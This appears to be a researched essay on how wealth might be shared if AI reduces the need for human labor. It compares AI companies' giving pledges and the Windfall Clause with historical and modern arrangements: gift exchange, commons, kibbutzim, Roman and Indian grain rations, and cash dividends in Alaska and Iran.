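A rich person may also give without anyone asking, and in the highlands of Papua New Guinea this was a way to gain power. Andrew Strathern described the system, called moka, in *The Rope of Moka* (1971). Around Mount Hagen, men gave each other pigs and pearl shells, and a partner was supposed to return more than he had received. A man who kept many partners in his debt became a "big-man", whose power rested on his reputation and not on a formal office. Those who couldn't keep up lost standing, and some of the poorest attached themselves to a big-man and helped raise the pigs he gave away. In a 1974 film, a big-man named Ongka hands over hundreds of pigs, some cows and a truck, and tells the recipients that he has knocked them down by giving so much.

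This suggests a reason owners of AI might share even if they needed nobody's labor. People with more money than they can spend still compete for admiration, and giving is one way to get it. But donors often care most about impressing each other. Ongka's gifts were meant for rivals in another group, and a billionaire may likewise get more credit from her peers for funding a new telescope than for paying a million electricity bills.

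Big-men also needed their followers to raise pigs, which gave followers some leverage. Most people who receive a modern philanthropist's money can't repay it and have nothing to withhold, so the philanthropist chooses the cause, the amount and the date, and recipients can only accept or go without.

She may not have to give up much power either. The anthropologist Annette Weiner described "keeping-while-giving", in which people let some valuables circulate to keep the ones that carry their rank. The seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, could do something similar with shares and votes. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, a company they control holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic's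 founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder could give away 98% of the stock and still help decide how to cast those votes.

A separate trust elects most of the board, which limits the founders' control. The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

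### What AI companies have promised

AI companies and their founders have promised sums that are enormous by the standards of charity. The table lists the largest promises as of early December 2026.

| Promise | Approximate value | What could be enforced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's holdings | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | A state attorney general can sue if a charity misuses its assets |
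| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Very little by outsiders, since the company owns the fund |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match | $76 billion | Completed gifts are final, but the money may sit in an account for years |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | Nothing, since the founders can revoke it |

OpenAI's foundation has the strongest legal position. It owns 26% of the company and appoints its board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). But it has been slow to spend. In 2025 it gave away about $41 million (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*), or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at year-end. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). By December it had approved that much and paid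 out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese summary of a New York Times report (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*). American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion.

Anthropic put 5% of its shares into its fund, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) says the fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations", which could include workers who lose their jobs. Anthropic set the fund up as a wholly owned company rather than a charity so that it could switch between different forms of giving. That flexibility makes the fund less accountable. When Anthropic announced the fund in October, it hadn't said who would oversee it or who would receive the money, according to *Anthropic Leaves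 Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (EconoTimes, 2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the fund still had no timetable for payments a month later.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. In Delaware, where it is registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company they generally need at least $2 million worth of shares, so most people who lose their jobs couldn't sue.

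Canelakes cites estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company's match could add $53 billion. Much of this may go into donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The donor can't take the money back, but no law sets a deadline for paying it out. The founders may well keep their pledges, but the registration statement calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who expects AI donors to feel unusual urgency but also says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

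Even if everyone pays, the amounts are small compared with wages. Pollard cites an estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. American employers pay their workers more than that every day. If the companies and the giving both grew tenfold, a year's giving would replace a little over eight days of today's pay. The money could still do a lot for the poorest. Divided among the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, $37 billion a year is about $46 each per year, and many of them live on less than $3 a day.

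### A promise that a court could enforce

The Windfall Clause would replace companies' revocable promises with a contract. A company would sign it with a distributor, an organization set up to receive the money and pass it on, and the distributor could sue if the company didn't pay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe and colleagues turned it into a proposal.

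Corporate directors can't simply give away shareholders' money, so O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing a pledge to share windfall profits would be cheap. If a company puts the chance of ever owing $250 billion at one in a thousand, the expected cost is $250 million, and it might gain that much in goodwill from employees, customers and governments.

This reasoning works best while a windfall seems unlikely. If the chance were 5%, the same promise would have an expected cost of $12.5 billion and be harder for directors to defend. Investors now value Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion, so the cheapest time to sign has probably passed. None of the promises in the table is a Windfall Clause.

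A company that signed would also worry that investors might prefer its rivals. A firm that owed $250 billion under the sample schedule would give up about a tenth of its profits, which is a real disadvantage but a smaller one than many ordinary taxes impose.

Enforcement is a bigger weakness, because the contract is only between the company and the distributor. If the company chooses the distributor's board, or later offers the distributor a smaller lump sum to cancel the contract, the intended recipients may have no way to object.

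OpenAI once had something similar. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The company dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, long before any investor was likely to reach it. Instead, the foundation got its stake and some rights to further shares. That may be a good trade, but the people the cap was meant to benefit had no vote on it.

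In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a tax on itself to pay for the jobs that AI destroys, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026). If Congress passed such a tax, a company that changed its mind couldn't cancel it, though it could lobby for repeal.

### Pastures and canals

Recipients have far more control when they run the pool themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals that their users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she looked for what the lasting arrangements had in common.

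These pools had clear boundaries, so everyone knew who could use the resource. The rules suited local conditions and tied what people took to what they contributed. Most users could help change those rules, and the monitors either were users or answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated violations, and there was a cheap local way to settle disputes. The government let users organize. Large systems consisted of small groups nested inside bigger ones.

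In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbors could count the cows, and the official who caught a cheat kept half the fine. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found good support overall for Ostrom's conditions.

Ostrom's cases offer little evidence about people who have nothing to contribute. In Törbel, a villager with no hay could not send cows to the shared pasture, and an outsider who bought land in the village got no right to use the pasture. Each case also involved between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource and worked to maintain it.

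A group of households could own a data center in the same way, with elected monitors and published accounts. Good rules can protect a pool, but the households would first need the money to buy the data center. At a return of 8%, a family that wanted $60,000 a year would need $750,000 of capital, so a thousand such families would need $750 million.

### How the kibbutzim shared, and why many stopped

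The Israeli kibbutzim went further than most commons, because their members pooled nearly everything and owned almost nothing privately. The first dates from 1910, and there are now about 270, typically with a few hundred people each. Members ate in a common dining hall, and for decades a member who managed a factory got the same as one who washed dishes.

The economist Ran Abramitzky explains in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018) how equal sharing survived on kibbutzim. Equal pay gives people a reason to work less, but members lived and worked together, so gossip about shirkers spread quickly. Equal pay also attracts people who expect to earn little elsewhere, so kibbutzim screened applicants and put them through a trial period. The hardest problem was keeping talented members who could earn more in a city. Common ownership helped, because members who left couldn't take a share of the property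 with them.

These defenses weakened in the 1980s. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily, and a national program to stop inflation left them with debts they couldn't repay. Members' expected living standards fell just as skilled people were finding better opportunities outside. Abramitzky found that more educated members were more likely to leave, and that richer kibbutzim were more likely to keep equal sharing. By about 2010, roughly three quarters of kibbutzim had introduced some differences in pay, usually with a safety net for members who earned little.

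If wages collapsed, the problems that did the most damage to equal sharing in kibbutzim might disappear. City employers would no longer lure engineers away, and it wouldn't matter much whether members worked hard. A kibbutz that owned enough machines could share their output equally, and evidence from the richer kibbutzim suggests that its members might be content to do so. But owners of capital, rather than skilled workers, would now have the most to lose from joining. They would stay out, and a kibbutz whose members had no capital would have very little to share.

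### Accountability at close range

Small pools do very well on accountability. A Törbel farmer could see how many cows his neighbors grazed, and a kibbutz member could question the treasurer at the weekly meeting. In larger organizations, ownership alone doesn't produce this accountability. About 900 electric cooperatives supply power to some 42 million Americans, who own them and can vote for their boards. In 2016 the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local ownership, found that turnout was below 10% in most of the cooperatives it had figures for.

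A small pool is harder for managers to capture, for the same reasons, but its members can themselves become a narrow group that keeps the benefits from others. Kibbutz factories, for example, hired outside workers who had no share in the common property. With gifts, the donor controls the money from the start, so recipients are in no position to notice if someone diverts it.

The stability of sharing arrangements has varied with what people share. Törbel's pasture lasted for centuries because grass grows back. Chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so a cooperative that lived on income from them would have to keep some of it for replacements, even when members wanted to spend it. Demand sharing and family support can survive almost any change of ruler, but they fail when everyone runs short at the same time.

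Small groups can try to insure each other by joining a federation. In the kibbutz movements, stronger kibbutzim helped weaker ones. But in the 1980s too many kibbutzim were in debt at once for this to work, and they needed agreements with the banks and the Israeli government to write off part of what they owed.

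## Goods, rations and services handed out from a center

A center that collects from a whole country can cope with more shocks than a federation of kibbutzim can, since a drought in one district seldom ruins all the others. For most of history such centers handed out goods such as barley, bread, cloth and beer. Modern governments also provide services such as schooling and surgery, and some technologists would add computing power.

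### Four places to lose a sack of rice

To distribute goods from a center, officials collect them, store them, count the stock and the people due a share, and issue the shares. India's ration system, which supplies grain to about 800 million people, has had trouble with all four steps.

India's food agency buys too much grain because it takes whatever rice and wheat farmers offer at the official price. In January 2026 it held about four times as much rice as its own rules require, according to PRS's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, a budget review by an Indian research group. Storing the surplus costs money. Grain that spilled or disappeared on the way to and from the warehouses cost 16.5 billion rupees over five years, very little for a program that now costs more than 2 trillion rupees a year.

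When clerks count families for rations, a dishonest one can invent a family and sell its rations, and a careless one can remove a real family from the list. By December 2025 officials had deleted 67.7 million ration cards. Some were fakes or duplicates, and others belonged to people who had died or moved.

At the shop, a dealer can give a customer four kilos of rice when she is owed five, or charge her four rupees a kilo when the official price is three. Both have happened in the state of Bihar. He can also hand over bad grain. *PDS in Bihar* (Khera 2015) reports that 19% of households surveyed there complained about the quality of their rice.

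### What Hawaiian chiefs did with the surplus

In 1962 Elman Service suggested that chiefs had gained power by providing for people. If people on the coast fished and people in the hills farmed, a chief could collect from both and give each what they lacked. If he was right, that would be encouraging for anyone who expects to live on what a government hands out.

The archaeologist Timothy Earle tested the idea in Hawaii, which had some of the largest and most elaborate chiefdoms on record. *A reappraisal of redistribution* (Earle 1977) found that the chiefs used much of what they collected to support themselves and their followers. Commoners had little need of a chief to bring them fish or vegetables. Earle's *Case Study* explains that a community's land on the western islands typically ran about ten kilometers from the mountains to the sea, so most families could farm, fish and gather for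 themselves. Where farms and fishing grounds lay farther apart, relatives shared with each other.

Families got land to live on, and in return they worked the chief's plots and supplied him with goods. According to *Redistribution and the Political Economy* (Earle, 2011), some of the surplus went into irrigation and fishponds, which produced more food but also more surplus for the chief to collect. The rest supported warriors, priests, ceremonies and temples. Once a year the paramount chief toured his island as the god Lono and received gifts at each community's shrine. If the gifts looked meager, his warriors could ransack the community, according to *Chiefs, Chieftaincies, Chiefdoms, and Chiefly Confederacies* (Earle, 2011).

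Earle came to think the usual picture of chiefs as redistributors was "most probably false", though evidence from one group of islands can't prove that no chief anywhere rose by feeding people. A modern government that collects half of everything the machines produce may likewise look generous, but an assessor needs to know how much of it reaches people outside the government and its security forces.

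### Why the Inca fed their workers

The Inca empire, which ruled much of western South America until the Spanish conquest in the 1530s, was very good at storing and counting goods. It had nearly 500 storehouses at the town of Huánuco Pampa and more than 2,000 in the upper Mantaro Valley. Officials kept accounts on sets of knotted cords called quipus. After the conquest, Wanka lords in the Mantaro Valley used quipus to record what the Spaniards took from them over some twenty years, then presented the records to a Spanish court in Lima to ask for repayment.

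Most of the empire had no money, so the state taxed people by making them work. Households took turns at the mita, a labor service in which they built roads and bridges, fought in the army or farmed state land. While they served, the state fed them from its stores and gave them maize beer. It also used the stores for gifts to local lords, whose loyalty it needed.

Villagers under the Inca mostly lived on what they grew themselves. Some European writers later took the Inca system for an early welfare state, a view the anthropologist John Murra rejected as an illusion. Earle, who studied the Wanka, found that the Inca conquest of their region brought roads, warehouses and garrisons but changed little in the villages. The storehouses may have helped some districts through bad harvests, though historians disagree about how often.

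The Inca are strong evidence that a center can store food for a huge territory and keep track of it without writing. But they fed road builders because they wanted roads, and a state with machines to build its roads would lose that reason to feed anyone.

### Rome's free grain

Rome is the best premodern counterexample. In 123 BC the politician Gaius Gracchus passed a law that let citizens living in the city buy a monthly ration of grain at a low price. In 58 BC another politician, Publius Clodius, made the ration free. Recipients did no work in exchange, and the distributions continued for more than five centuries with one short break. The state later replaced the monthly grain with daily bread, probably under the emperor Aurelian in the 270s, according to Virlouvet (1995).

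Julius Caesar cut the number of people receiving Rome's grain dole from 320,000 to 150,000 by excluding those with other means, according to the historian Theodor Mommsen's account in Ellopos' *Reform of the Distribution of Corn*. Augustus later settled on about 200,000. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feeding the City* compares these recipients and their families, around 520,000 people, with a total population of between 790,000 and 1,090,000, which means they made up about half to two thirds of the city.

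A ration was about 33 kilos of wheat a month, enough for a man and perhaps his wife, as Ancient Roman History 31-14's *Augustus and the Plebs* notes. It didn't cover rent, oil or clothes, so most recipients still had to earn something. The dole shows that a state can keep feeding people without requiring them to work, but not that it will support them completely.

Farmers in Egypt, North Africa and Sicily supplied much of the grain for Rome's dole as tax or rent, but had no claim to the free ration themselves. With 200,000 recipients, the dole used roughly 80,000 tonnes a year, perhaps a fifth of what Egypt and North Africa shipped to the city.

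Roman emperors took credit for the grain supply by putting its goddess, Annona, on their coins, and they had good reason to keep the grain coming. According to the biographer Suetonius, Augustus considered abolishing the grain dole but expected that someone would bring it back to win popularity. During a shortage in AD 51, a crowd in the Forum pelted Claudius with crusts of bread, and he soon offered to compensate merchants for ships lost in winter storms. In 190, rioters angry about the price of food got Commodus to have his chief minister killed.

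Rome's poor had leverage over the emperor because they lived within walking distance of his palace and because he had rivals who would have fed them in his place. People who depend on AI output may have neither advantage, especially if the AI's owners live abroad.

### How India reduced its losses

India's system is more useful for judging modern rations because it covers more than half the people in a large democracy and researchers have measured how much of the grain goes missing. Most recipients are entitled to five kilos of rice or wheat a month, which has been free since 2023. The poorest households get 35 kilos a month. PRS puts this year's cost at 0.6% of GDP, or about 2,800 rupees (roughly $30) per recipient.

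Researchers estimate leakage by comparing the grain that leaves government warehouses with the grain that households say they received. *Understanding Leakages in the Public Distribution System* (Drèze and Khera, 2015) does this with two national surveys, one of which is the source of the state figures below. For 2022–23, ICRIER's *Rationalising Public Distribution System in India* puts leakage at 28%, while an article summarized by the exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi puts it at 22%.

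| Share of grain that didn't reach households | 2004–05 | 2011–12 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, lower estimate | 49% | 32% | 22% |
| India, higher estimate | 54% | 42% | 28% |
| Bihar | 91% | 24% | – |
| Chhattisgarh | 52% | 9% | – |
| Uttar Pradesh | 58% | 58% | – |
| Gujarat | 52% | 68% | – |

The government told parliament that the 28% figure is wrong because grain leaving the warehouses includes reserves, grain in transit and grain for other welfare programs (Rajya Sabha, *Addressing the PDS Leakage*, 2025). Grain in transit shouldn't matter much, since about as much is in transit at the end of the year as at the start. Grain for other programs could matter more. Drèze and Khera found that mistake, among others, in an earlier estimate that put leakage in 2011–12 at 47% instead of 42%. But correcting for it would still leave a leakage problem, and PRS says no recent public data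 would settle the question.

Wider coverage seems to have helped much more of the grain reach households. In 1997 India replaced a nearly universal ration system with one targeted at the poor (NCAER 2022). Families above the poverty line kept a leftover quota that changed from year to year, so many of them didn't know what they were due, and dealers sold their grain on the black market. In 2011–12 about 67% of that quota went missing, compared with 30% of the quota for poorer families. A 2013 law entitled most households to a fixed amount. After Bihar implemented it, about three quarters of rural households had a ration card, most people knew they were due five kilos each, and surveyed cardholders received close to 80% of their entitlement.

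An experiment in Indonesia supports the idea that people get more when they know what they are owed. In several hundred villages, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues arranged for the government to mail cards to families who qualified for subsidized rice. Families in those villages received 26% more subsidy than families in the other villages, apparently because they could bargain better with local officials.

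Digital records have helped more when officials used them to check dealers. Chhattisgarh and Odisha computerized their records, but they also took ration shops away from private dealers and had grain delivered to the shop door, so nobody can tell how much each reform contributed. In a large experiment in Jharkhand, Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues found that fingerprint checks alone didn't reduce leakage, but did cut benefits by about 10% for people who hadn't linked an ID to their ration card. A fingerprint proves that a recipient came to the shop, but the dealer can still give her four kilos and record five. Leakage fell substantially once the state used the transaction records to decide how much new grain to send each shop, though many honest recipients also lost rations.

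Audits probably help too, although some of the best evidence comes from road building. When Benjamin Olken worked with Indonesia's government to raise the chance of an audit on village road projects from 4% to 100%, the share of spending that went missing fell by eight percentage points.

India's worst remaining problem may be that some people never get a ration card. The law covers 67% of the population, but the government still uses the 2011 census, so the limit has stayed at about 813 million people while the population has grown by 18%. The same percentage today would cover roughly 960 million, so nearly 150 million places have been lost even though the right to food was never repealed. The government says it can't update the figure until it has results from the next census, due in 2027.

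### Services and computing power

Services are harder to steal than rice, because nobody can resell a math lesson. In 2017 researchers at University College London proposed extending Britain's free schools and health care into "universal basic services". Their plan would add free local buses, basic phone and internet access, 1.5 million rent-free homes, and meals for households that might otherwise go hungry. They estimated the cost at £42 billion a year, or about 2.3% of GDP.

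Public services usually fall short because staff don't turn up. Surveyors who made unannounced visits to Indian government schools and clinics in 2002 and 2003 found 25% of teachers and 40% of health workers absent. AI tutors and doctors would avoid this problem, and they could make good services far cheaper. But a service can also get worse without an announced cut. The waiting list for hospital treatment in England grew from about 4.6 million cases in early 2020 to nearly 7.8 million in 2023. Patients with money can pay for treatment elsewhere, and when enough of them do, the service loses the users whose complaints ministers are most likely to hear.

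Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, which they could use, sell or donate. An advantage of compute over rice is that people can make things with it. A recipient could use it to teach her children, run a small business or appeal a ministry's decision to stop her neighbor's rations. But she would have to sell some of it to pay for food and housing unless she got those another way.

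The value of her allotment therefore depends heavily on whether it is set in tokens or as a share of computing hardware. Suppose she gets a billion tokens a year, and a million tokens sell for $1. Her allotment is worth $1,000. If the price then falls two-hundredfold in a year, as it recently has, the same tokens will teach her children just as well but sell for only $5. A fixed share of the country's chips would probably hold its value better, especially if hardware becomes a bottleneck, as Growiec and colleagues expect.

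Whoever runs the data center would have more power over a person who receives a compute ration than a grain dealer has over a person who receives grain. The operator could see what she asked, block some uses, switch her to a weaker model or cut her off. Companies already give compute away on their own terms. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, but those who accepted had no right to a second year. A legal allotment would need privacy rules, a guaranteed quality of model and a choice of providers.

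### Food or money

A ration protects people from rising prices. Five kilos of rice cost India's food agency about 200 rupees. If the price rose by a quarter, 200 rupees in cash would buy only four kilos, while the ration would still be five. Linking the cash to a price index would solve part of this problem, though the index might not reflect a local shortage. *What Is the cost of providing one rupee of support to the poor* (2015) finds that Indian rations work well where food is expensive and markets are hard to reach, but that their biggest weakness is giving everyone the same thing.

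Handing out goods can also lower prices for everyone nearby. When Mexico's government gave some villages boxes of food and others cash of equal value, Jesse Cunha and colleagues found that the boxes lowered local food prices by about 4%, while the cash hardly changed them. This effect could matter most for housing if wages collapse. If everyone in a crowded city receives another $500 a month, landlords will take some of it by raising rents. Building public homes instead would add to the supply.

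Goods are also harder for creditors to seize. In 2017 Jharkhand tried replacing rations with cash in one area near Ranchi, and banks deducted some recipients' money to cover their debts. Others went to the bank several times to check whether the payment had arrived. A survey found that nearly 97% of recipients opposed the change, and the government dropped it after ten months. A hungry family can still sell its rice, but that takes more effort than an automatic deduction from its account.

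Despite these advantages, rations limit people's choices. Indians have been eating less cereal for years, but PRS notes that the ration is still almost entirely rice and wheat. Vouchers may be a good compromise for food. Banerjee and colleagues found that targeted families received 46% more assistance after Indonesia replaced rice deliveries with vouchers for rice and eggs, largely because local officials could no longer share the rice with other families. The government still decided what people could buy, but it had fewer chances to lose the goods in delivery.

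### Stability, accountability and capture

Rations can last a long time, but only while the center controls their source. Rome's distributions shrank after the Vandals took Carthage in 439, and with it much of Africa's grain. Constantinople had its own free bread until 618, when the emperor Heraclius ended it as the Persians were conquering Egypt. A country that distributes a foreign company's AI services would be in a similar position, because it could lose them in a trade dispute. It would be much safer with its own data centers and a model it could run without the company's permission.

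Recipients can hold the local distributor to account more easily than the center. A fixed, well-known entitlement works so well because anyone with a scale can check whether they got five kilos. But recipients can't see how much the center collected, what it paid or who got the rest, so they depend on published accounts and auditors. With AI services, they can't even check their own share very well, because a slightly worse model is much harder to spot than a missing kilo.

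Capture often begins with the suppliers, because a government that gives things away has to buy or make them. India overfills its warehouses partly to benefit its grain farmers, who defend the system fiercely. In 2021, after a year of protests, they forced the government to repeal three farm laws that many of them saw as a threat to guaranteed purchases. Their resistance has probably helped to protect the rations, since replacing them with cash would upset the farmers too. AI companies paid to supply everyone's compute would defend the program just as reliably, and would lobby for a high price and against letting recipients take money instead.

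## Cash dividends from a common fund

A common fund can pay cash dividends to people without wages. Revenue from oil, or one day from AI, goes into the fund, and the state invests it. A rule fixes how much leaves the fund each year (the draw). The state decides how much of the draw goes to dividends, which are split equally among all members. Because it pays people in cash, the government doesn't have to buy rice, guard it or decide what anyone eats.

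A law can protect the fund's principal, the money that stays invested, without protecting the dividend. A state could leave the principal untouched and spend all the returns on its military instead of paying them out.

The principal also needs protection from inflation. Suppose a fund of $100 billion earns 8% a year while prices rise by 3%. If the state spends the whole $8 billion every year, the fund will still hold $100 billion after 24 years, but the money will buy about half as much. To preserve the fund's purchasing power, the state has to reinvest $3 billion in the first year and can spend the other $5 billion.

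### Alaska's formula and the 2016 veto

Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982. In the 1970s its legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million. Voters responded in 1976 by amending the state constitution to put at least 25% of the state's oil royalties and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest the principal but can't spend it without another constitutional amendment, which voters would have to approve.

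Under the amendment, the fund's income goes to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". In 1982 the legislature adopted a formula for sharing some of that income. The state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total, and pays half of that as dividends, split equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $3 billion in each of the five years, 600,000 eligible residents would get $2,625 each. Children are eligible, and so are refugees and foreigners with permanent residence, as long as they have lived in Alaska for a year. The dividend ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015.

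By 2016 the price of oil had collapsed and the state had a huge deficit. The legislature approved $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Each Alaskan got $1,022. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker said the cut was necessary to preserve future dividends. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority, but they didn't hold a vote.

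State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the phrase "unless otherwise provided by law" had allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, so the money should move automatically and the governor had nothing to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution bans reserving revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted legislators to weigh all spending against other needs each year. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out, so the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

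The legislature had appropriated money for the dividend every year since 1982. Alaskans had seen the formula followed for 34 years and could easily have thought the payment was a right, but it depended on legislators and governors choosing to follow the formula.

### The dividend in 2026

Legislators have since abandoned the formula, which they widely consider unaffordable, and now set the amount themselves, according to Fortune (2025). Since 2018 a separate law has limited the total draw to about 5% of the fund's average value over five years. This limit helps preserve the fund but doesn't determine how much of the draw goes to dividends. In 2024 the legislature put a quarter of the draw toward Permanent Fund dividends (PFDs), according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024).

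In April 2026, with oil prices high, a committee of the Alaska House proposed a dividend of roughly $3,800, about what the old formula would have paid. This would have used nearly half of the state's $3 billion rainy day fund, and drawing on that fund requires a three-quarters vote in both chambers (KYUK, *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*, 2026). The House instead passed a budget with a $1,500 dividend, by 21 votes to 19 (KTOO, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). The Senate wanted $1,000, and in October the state began paying nearly 600,000 people that amount, plus $200 each toward energy costs (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Schools got $115 million of the year's extra oil money (Smith, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven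 oil revenue bonus*, 2026).

Alaska's Permanent Fund was worth $91.9 billion in its latest annual report and sent the state $3.8 billion, about two thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). If the state had divided the $3.8 billion equally among dividend recipients, each would have received about $6,300. Instead, the state, which has no income tax or statewide sales tax, spent most of the money on public services.

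### Whether recipients defend their dividend

Jay Hammond, the governor who proposed the fund, hoped that Alaskans who received a check every year would guard the fund against politicians. People who work on basic income often argue similarly that a payment to everyone is safer than a payment only to the poor, because everyone has a reason to defend it.

Hammond seems to have been right about the fund itself. In 1999, 83% of voters said no when the state asked whether it should spend some of the fund's earnings on government. In a 2017 survey, 40% of Alaskans said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives, and no legislature has been willing to skip a year's payment.

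The same people have been much less successful at defending the amount. Walker dropped his 2018 reelection campaign when he was well behind, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends and back pay for the earlier cuts. But an Alaskan governor can't increase items in the budget, only reduce them. In 2021 Dunleavy proposed $2,350, and legislative negotiators agreed on $1,100, according to Alaska Public Media (2021). By 2025 the amount was no longer contentious among budget negotiators, Alaska Public Media (2025) reported, even though, according to the Juneau Empire, the $1,000 they chose was the lowest dividend after inflation since payments began.

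One reason may be that dividend recipients also want teachers and snowplows, and most of them don't want an income tax. Cutting the dividend pays for public services without a new tax, but it takes the same amount from everyone. For a family of four, the difference between $3,800 and $1,000 per person comes to $11,200, which is 22% of a $50,000 income and about 2% of a $500,000 one. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* (2026) that the cuts make it harder for middle- and lower-income families to pay their bills. High earners, who would pay most of an income tax, have good reason to prefer a smaller dividend.

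Alaska isn't a very demanding test, because few people there live on the dividend. If it were most of their income, they would presumably fight harder to keep it, but they would also have no wages to fall back on if they lost.

### Whether people stop working

Until machines can do nearly everything, a dividend that led many people to quit their jobs would shrink the output it was meant to share. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, looked for this effect in Alaska. Almost everyone in the state gets the dividend, so they had no comparison group within Alaska. Instead, they built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, that resembled Alaska before 1982, and followed both through 2014.

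The share of people with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher in the real Alaska, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The share working part-time was 1.8 points (17%) higher, and married women seem to account for much of the increase. Some may have cut their hours, and others may have taken a part-time job when they would otherwise have had none.

Jones and Marinescu suspect that the dividend had two effects on employment that nearly canceled out. A study of lottery winners suggests that the extra income alone should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans also spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which hire more people as a result. Estimates from other research suggest that this spending should have raised employment by about 1 point.

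The results fit that explanation but don't prove it. The margin of error runs from a loss of 3.0 points, or roughly one job in twenty, to a gain of 3.3. The dividend was also small, at about $3,900 a year for an average family, so few people could have afforded to quit because of it.

### Iran's shrinking payment

Iran paid its people much more relative to what they earned. In December 2010 the government raised the prices of bread and energy, which it had subsidized heavily, to between two and nine times their old level. In return it began paying 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45, for nearly every Iranian. The money came from the higher prices and other government revenue, not from an invested fund. *Social protection in Iran* (Haji Hosseini and Bilo, 2022) reports that 73 million people, about 90% of the population, received the payments in 2011, and that they cost over 6% of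 GDP.

Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei's *Cash transfers and labor supply* (2018) reports that the payments equaled 28% of the median income per person. Their summary for the International Growth Centre, *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?* (2018), reports that the payments came to 44% of income for the poorest fifth of households, even after higher energy bills, and 3% for the richest fifth.

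Many Iranians believed that the money made poor people lazy. To test this, Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei compared households that received the payments from the start with the roughly 30% that had registered late and missed the first three months. During those months, the amount people worked changed no more in the households with the money than in those without it. The economists also found that in families where the payments were a larger part of income, women and the self-employed worked somewhat more, perhaps because the money paid for childcare or helped a small business expand. In an earlier version of the study, they found one exception, young people with weak ties to the labor market, who worked less.

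These results are more reassuring than Alaska's because the payments were large. But they cover only the first years, and the first comparison covers only three months, when few people would have given up a job for a new program that might not last.

Recipients in Iran succeeded in staying on the list. Haji Hosseini and Bilo report that the government tried several times to drop the richest households, and that an attempt to remove the richest 30% failed for political reasons. President Hassan Rouhani proposed ending the program in his 2018 budget, but parliament rejected the idea. His proposal may have helped set off the protests that spread through Iranian cities that winter.

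Inflation eroded the value of the payment, which Rouhani had been unable to cut. The payment stayed at 455,000 rials until May 2022. It initially cut the poverty rate from 22.5% to 10.6%, but Enami and Lustig (2018), in *Inflation and the Erosion of the Poverty Reduction Impact*, estimate that about 40% of this effect had disappeared after five years. By 2021 the payment was worth about $1.50. This erosion required no proposal or vote, so parliament had no opportunity to block it.

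In 2022 the government added new payments of 3 or 4 million rials for all but the richest tenth. By April 2025 their value had fallen to between $3.74 and $5, according to Iran International (2025). The Financial Tribune reported that in January 2026, with inflation above 40% and protests under way, the government introduced a monthly credit of 10 million rials (about $7) for some 80 million people. They could spend it only on essential goods.

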